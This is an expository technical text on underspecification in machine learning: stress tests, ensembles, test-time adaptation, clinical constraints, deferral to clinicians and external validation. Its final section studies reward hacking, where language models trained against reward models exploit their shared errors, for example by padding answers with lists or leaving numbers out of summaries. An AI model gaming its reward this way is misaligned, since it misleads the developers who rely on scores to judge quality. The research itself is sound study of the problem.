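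The third premise is the easiest to dispute. For a shift like the one from CIFAR-10 to its newly collected test set, models with equal held-out accuracy probably differ very little. But researchers know this only because they tested about a thousand models on labelled photographs from the new set. Without such evidence, an engineer can't tell whether a new shift will resemble that one or the shift to a new hospital in Camelyon17, where equally accurate models gave very different results.

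The contract does cover some shifts. Suppose that the correct answers stay the same and the shift only changes how common each kind of input is, with none becoming more than $B$ times as common. Then

$$R_Q(f)\le B\,R_P(f),$$

because in the worst case all the model's mistakes fall on the inputs that became $B$ times as common. If a group that makes up a tenth of the training data makes up all the patients at a new clinic, $B$ is 10, and a model with a 1% error rate will be wrong on at most 10% of them. For a group that makes up 0.5% of the data, $B$ is 200 and the bound is useless.

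If the training data contain no trucks on lawns, no finite $B$ exists and the held-out test implies nothing about such pictures. Moldovan and colleagues relate this to a lack of *positivity*, the requirement in causal inference that every relevant combination of conditions has some chance of appearing in the data. Trusting a model's answers about trucks on lawns therefore requires information from outside the held-out test.

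### Choosing a model by stress test

A stress test can supply some of that information. The simplest way to use one is to train many copies of a model and keep the one with the best result. If the results follow a bell curve, the best of 50 copies will on average be about 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. For the 50 ResNet-50 networks on pixelated images, that is an improvement from a mean of 19.7% to roughly 25%.

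The chosen copy's expected gain on any other test is $2.2\rho$ standard deviations, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the copies' results on the two tests. If the results are uncorrelated, the expected gain is zero. Among the ResNet-50 copies, the correlations between results on different corruptions were weak, and all their 95% confidence intervals included zero.

A model that does well on one test may not do well on another, even if both seem to measure the same skill. Across the 100 BERT models, scores on two versions of the same spelling test had a correlation of about 0.8. But scores on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which word matching fails, had a correlation of at most 0.2 with scores on any other stress test, including one that was also about word overlap. With a correlation of 0.2, the best of 50 models on one test would on average score less than half a standard deviation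 above the mean on the other.

Small stress tests add another problem, because part of the top-scoring copy's lead is due to chance. Suppose the copies' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 1 point, and each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The top scorer among 50 copies will appear to be about 5 points above average, but its true lead will be about 1 point. An engineer needs fresh test data to estimate that true lead.

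Selection also becomes impractical when there are many requirements. If half the copies pass each test and the results are independent, about 1.6 of 50 copies will pass five tests. For ten tests, developers would need to train about 1,000 copies to expect one to pass them all.

Engineers can't easily know in advance which behaviours they need to test. Moldovan and colleagues used different random seeds to train 20 versions of word2vec, an older method that represents words as lists of numbers. All scored between 76.2% and 76.7% on word analogies. The versions consistently showed gender associations, but whether an association with race was statistically significant often depended on the seed. An engineer who tested only for gender associations would have missed this effect.

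For this reason, the researchers recommend developing good methods for building stress tests for each application instead of standardising on a few benchmarks. D'Amour and Heller add that this work must continue after deployment, because the requirements and the world in which people use the model change.

### Averaging against selecting

An ensemble avoids having to choose one model from $\mathcal F^*$, but Moldovan and colleagues argue against treating this as a general solution. Every model in $\mathcal F^*$ performs well on familiar data, so averaging them should only help there, but some may be bad on shifted data. An average that includes those models may do worse than a carefully chosen single model.

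They tested this by averaging the predictions of more and more of the 50 ResNet-50 networks and comparing the result with the best single network. On clean images, averaging improved accuracy substantially. Averaging also helped on the stress tests, but it took more networks to beat the best single one there, especially where the networks' results varied a lot. On pixelated images, even the average of all 50 did not beat the best single network.

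The best network in this comparison is the one with the highest accuracy on the stress test. Finding it requires labelled examples of the shift, so this method works only when the shift is known in advance and some examples of it are labelled. The network that is best on pixelated images, for instance, has no particular advantage on other corruptions.

That is the situation for which advocates of averaging make their case. *The Case for Bayesian Deep Learning* recommends Bayesian model averaging over betting everything on one parameter setting, as does *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, the work that Moldovan and colleagues cite when they depart from this position. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), on forecasting the El Niño climate cycle, gives a more concrete reason. The guarantee that an ensemble scores no worse than its members' average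 holds not only for the Brier score but for any convex loss, including the negative log-likelihood,

$$-\log\Bigl(\frac1M\sum_m p_m\Bigr)\le\frac1M\sum_m(-\log p_m),$$

where $p_m$ is the probability that member $m$ gives to the true class.

If the strange picture in the earlier example is a cat, the three networks have an average loss of 1.17, and the ensemble has a loss of 0.60. An engineer who picks one network at random before the label is known should expect a loss of 1.17 in that case.

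The guarantee doesn't extend to accuracy. If three networks choose between two classes and give the correct one probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.05, two of them are right, but the average is 0.36, so the ensemble is wrong. The comparison on pixelated images measured accuracy, so its result doesn't contradict the guarantee. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* also reports that ensembles tend to generalise better than any of their members in practice, but this was not true on the pixelated images.

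Averaging models is therefore better unless a reliable test can identify the good ones, in which case selection is better. Moldovan and colleagues suggest combining the two by averaging only the models that meet the application's requirements. This would remove the models known to be bad and keep the benefit of averaging for everything the tests don't cover.

### Several adaptations of one network

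Another approach, *test-time adaptation*, adjusts some of a trained network's parameters after deployment, using the unlabelled inputs the network receives. Without labels, it usually lowers the entropy of the predictions, which makes the network more certain of its answers.

This creates a new form of underspecification, because many different adjustments lower entropy equally well. Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, ran an existing adaptation method five times on heavily blurred ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed:

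| Seed | Final entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.247 | 45.1% |
| 1 | 0.241 | 34.6% |
| 2 | 0.245 | 41.8% |
| 3 | 0.249 | 32.9% |
| 4 | 0.244 | 37.5% |

The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy, so choosing a run by its entropy would have been a mistake. If these figures are averages over all the images, the adapted networks typically gave their chosen class a probability above 0.9 but misclassified more than half the images.

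Shamsi and colleagues' method keeps several adapted versions of the network and averages their predictions. The versions share most of their parameters and differ only in the normalisation layers, which rescale the network's internal values. An extra term in the loss pushes the versions apart, since otherwise they tend to adapt in similar ways. The most effective form of this term makes the networks respond to different changes in the input.

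The researchers report improvements of 3–4% when several kinds of corruption are mixed, 2–3% when images arrive one at a time, and 1–2.5% when some classes become more common than others. These gains are small next to the 12-point spread between seeds. The method also can't correct an error that comes from the shared layers, because every version has the same error.

### Constraints from domain knowledge

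Engineers can constrain the pipeline so that it cannot return some of the bad models, instead of testing models once they are finished. For example, early case counts don't determine every quantity in an epidemic model, so epidemiologists set some of them using data on how long patients carry a virus and how often people meet. Moldovan and colleagues argue that, if underspecification is the main problem, such a constraint need not lower held-out performance, because $\mathcal F^*$ already contains models that satisfy it.

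They tried this on the model that predicts acute kidney injury. About 2.2–2.4% of cases in the test data were positive, whatever the time of day. But among patients who had a creatinine test, the rate was 5.4% in the morning and 9.2% in the evening, because routine tests are usually done early in the day.

The tests with altered records show how much the random seed matters for individual patients. When the researchers moved records from between midnight and 6 a.m. to the evening and removed the less relevant laboratory tests, one network withdrew 1,700 of its warnings, and another that differed only in its seed withdrew 1,663. The two networks had only 646 withdrawn warnings in common.

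The researchers then trained a network without the time of day. On a held-out test of how well it found true cases with few false alarms, it scored 0.368, compared with 0.346 to 0.366 for the 15 original networks, so leaving out the time didn't hurt its performance. But the researchers could still predict the time of day from the new network's internal values with 85% accuracy, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four six-hour windows. Other parts of the record, such as the number of test results, evidently reveal the time. The researchers call this result preliminary and don't report how the new network responded to the altered records, so it may still depend on hospital routines.

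A constraint on a model's behaviour can be harder to bypass than the removal of an input. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) used the records of 85,432 US prostate cancer patients to predict whether each would be alive ten years after treatment. Their model, a large collection of decision trees, sometimes predicted better survival for a more advanced cancer stage with everything else the same.

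A survey of five clinicians identified nine features, including age and cancer stage, for which a higher value should never improve the predicted chance of survival. Models trained on the full training set with and without these rules both had an AUC of 0.77. On smaller samples, the rules improved performance with 100 or 200 patients and made no difference from 300 upwards. The differences between the two models' predictions shrank as the training set grew, but levelled off above zero.

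Six clinicians also compared explanations of the two models' predictions for 216 patients, without knowing how the models differed. The more the explanations differed, the more likely the clinicians were to prefer the model with the rules (p = 0.031). The evidence that doctors can recognise the difference is modest because only one clinician reviewed the explanations for each patient.

Unlike a test result, a rule built into the structure of the model applies to every input. If the trees can't predict better survival for a higher cancer stage, that remains true at a new hospital. But the rule guarantees only the direction of the effect, so a model that predicts a 75% chance of survival for everyone would satisfy all nine rules.

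Vallon and colleagues tested both models on a random fifth of the same patients, all diagnosed in 2004 or 2005, so the study doesn't show whether the rules help under shift. Reassuringly, they found that rules contradicting clinical experience harmed performance, but the held-out test can reveal a wrong rule only if the training data contradict it. A rule that forced the truck classifier to use only backgrounds would not hurt its performance on the held-out test. Trust in the nine rules should therefore rest on the clinicians' knowledge of cancer rather than on the unchanged AUC.

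### Referring cases to a person

Abstention is another option. Google researchers have built systems for it in medicine, including a detector for skin conditions missing from the training data (Roy and colleagues, 2021) and CoDoC (2023), which decides whether to rely on a diagnostic model or defer to a clinician. The diagnostic model then doesn't have to be reliable on every case, but the system must reliably recognise which cases to refer.

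Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have a condition the model never learned. A detector flags 80% of these patients and mistakenly flags 10% of the others, so a doctor sees 170 people. The model diagnoses the remaining 830. It is wrong about all 20 unflagged patients with such a condition and, at an error rate of 5%, about 40 or 41 of the other 810, for an overall error rate of 7.3%.

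| Patients with unfamiliar conditions | Referred to a doctor | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 5.0% |
| 100 | 170 | 7.3% |
| 200 | 240 | 10.0% |
| 400 | 380 | 17.3% |

The detector performs equally well in every row, yet the error rate more than triples. A clinic that wants to keep errors below some limit therefore has to know roughly how many unfamiliar cases to expect, and this number can change with the patient population. An increase in referrals gives some warning, but only while the detector keeps working. The detector is also a trained model, so a new camera could change the share of cases it flags.

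Referral also helps only if the person does better than the model on the cases referred. If the model is right on 70% of its low-confidence cases and doctors are right on 60% of the same cases, referring those cases makes the results worse. A confidence threshold doesn't account for the doctors' accuracy, but a deferral system such as CoDoC can. CoDoC needs cases with known diagnoses to learn when to defer, and what it learns at one hospital may not apply at another with different scanners or less experienced staff. The Plex results on retinal scans show that referring more cases can make results worse under shift.

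### External validation

Medical researchers call a test on patients from another place or period *external validation*. D'Amour and Heller point out that it has long been part of medical reporting guidelines such as TRIPOD, which covers studies of prediction models. TRIPOD+AI, the update for machine learning, lists what researchers should report about a model and its evaluation. It doesn't set a minimum level of performance, so a study can follow the guideline and still describe a weak test. Medical device regulators have further requirements, such as risk management and clinical validation.

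External validation measures the model's error on $Q$ instead of relying on an assumption about $Q$. If 2,000 patients at a second hospital are a fair sample of its patients, the model's error rate on them estimates its error rate at that hospital as precisely as a held-out test of the same size estimates it on $P$. But this result doesn't show how well the model will do at a third hospital. For that question, each hospital counts as one observation, however many patients it supplies.

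Suppose a model works well at all $k$ hospitals in a random sample. With 95% confidence, the share of all hospitals where it would fail is then below $1-0.05^{1/k}$:

| Hospitals tested, all successful | Upper limit on the share where the model fails |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

One successful external test is therefore very weak evidence that the model will work in hospitals in general. The evidence is weaker still because the hospitals that take part in studies are rarely a random sample. A hospital that wants to use the model would learn more from testing it on a few hundred of its own patients.

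Moldovan and colleagues warn that a stress-test result applies only to the trained model that was tested, not to its architecture or training method. They scored their five pretrained versions of BERT on StereoSet, which measures both language ability and reliance on social stereotypes. The highest and lowest overall scores were 3.35 points apart, more than the gap between the first and sixth models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, although those models differed in size, design and training data. If a company retrains a validated medical model with a new seed, it needs to validate the new model too.

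### Reward models under optimisation

In all these cases the shift comes from outside the system. When developers train a language model to please a *reward model*, the training itself causes the shift. A reward model gives a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. It learns from pairs of responses that people have compared, on the assumption that the probability of preferring $y_2$ to $y_1$ is

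$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_2)-r(x,y_1))}}.$$

Developers then adjust the language model to produce responses with high scores. As it changes, its responses become less like those in the comparison data, and it can raise its score by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. This is called *reward hacking*.

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested whether reward models are underspecified and whether ensembles help. The team, from Google DeepMind and Google Research, included D'Amour and Heller. At each of three model sizes, they pretrained the language model T5 five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times per task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, giving helpful answers in a conversation, and writing news summaries that agree with the article.

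The 25 reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4% with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But the models often made different choices in *best-of-n* selection, where a language model writes $n$ responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. When picking from 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining seeds chose different ones more than half the time, for both Reddit summaries and helpful answers.

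Reward models with the same pretraining shared some mistakes. When one reward model chose a response, others with the same pretraining rated it higher than those with different pretraining did. This gap remained as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. As the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model against one reward model, the reward models' rankings of the language model's responses agreed less and less, particularly if their pretraining differed.

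#### What an ensemble fixes

Reward models need a common baseline before their scores can be combined. Adding 10 to every score for a given prompt changes no preference, so two models can agree completely even if one gives a pair of responses scores of 1 and 0 and the other gives them 11 and 10. A median or minimum of such scores would be meaningless. The researchers therefore added a training penalty that keeps the sum of the two scores in each pair close to zero.

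They then compared ensembles of five reward models with different pretraining seeds, ensembles of five that shared their pretraining, and single reward models. For Reddit summaries with the largest reward models, they counted how often a response chosen by best-of-n beat one from the original language model, according to a larger reward model:

| Reward used for selection | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
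| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

The larger reward model learned from the same comparisons as the smaller models, so it may share some of their errors and overstate these win rates. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a language model that hadn't seen those comparisons, as a judge. Ensembles still did better than single reward models, but PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, the win rate fell as the model being trained moved further from its starting point.

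The method of combining scores mattered much less than the variety among the ensemble members. A plain average usually did about as well as more cautious rules, such as subtracting the standard deviation from the average. Ensembles helped little with writing accurate news summaries, and using different pretraining seeds made almost no difference there.

#### What an ensemble leaves in place

Errors that all the ensemble's members share remain a problem. When the researchers used the ensemble to train a language model to give helpful answers, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers, so people had shown no preference for them. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied more from the original post. News summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes it easier to avoid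 contradicting the article but makes the summaries less informative.

A simple calculation shows why more members don't solve this. Suppose that each reward model's score is the true quality of a response plus an error that all members share and an error of its own. Let all three vary independently from response to response, with a standard deviation of 1. Averaging $M$ members divides the variance of the individual errors by $M$ but leaves the shared error unchanged. If the system picks the best of 16 responses, the expected true quality of its choice, in standard deviations above average, is

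$$\frac{1.77}{\sqrt{1+1+1/M}}.$$

| Score used to choose among 16 responses | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.02 |
| Average of five | 1.19 |
| Average of an unlimited number | 1.25 |
| Average of five, without shared errors | 1.61 |
| True quality | 1.77 |

Five members already give most of the possible gain from averaging, but removing the shared error would help much more. The calculation is optimistic for reinforcement learning because it assumes that errors are equally large for all responses. During training, a language model can move towards responses where the shared error is larger, so true quality can fall while the score keeps rising.

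Disagreement between the members cannot reveal the problem in these cases, because every reward model gives the list or the long summary a high score, just as all three networks mistook a fox for a cat. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest methods that explicitly measure how far a response is from the comparison data. Such a method could detect that half the answers have become lists, but it would also penalise a response that is unusual because it is better.

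#### Cheaper ensembles

Other studies differ on how much ensembles help. Gleave and Irving reported negative results in 2022 and suspected that this was because their ensemble members all shared one pretrained model. Coste and colleagues were more optimistic in 2023, but they used artificial preference labels rather than human ones, as Eisenstein and colleagues did. The experiments with different pretraining seeds support Gleave and Irving's explanation, but the ensemble members still shared errors, so different seeds are not enough.

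Pretraining a large model five times takes a great deal of compute, so later work has mostly looked for ways to get variety with less. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model made of several specialised parts, describes some of them. One gives a single network several output layers. Another adds a small set of trainable weights for each ensemble member, and it worked better against reward hacking than the first in a comparison that *UMM-RM* cites. A third averages the parameters of several reward models into one, so that only one model has to be run.

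Eisenstein and colleagues note that the small added weights and the parameter averaging had been used only with members that share their pretraining. Ensembles built this way need fewer computing resources, but they lack the differences in pretraining that helped most in the 2023 experiments. They may still reduce the errors that arise in fine-tuning, but developers who use them should check directly for longer answers, more lists and missing details, because agreement among the members is weak evidence that the responses have improved.
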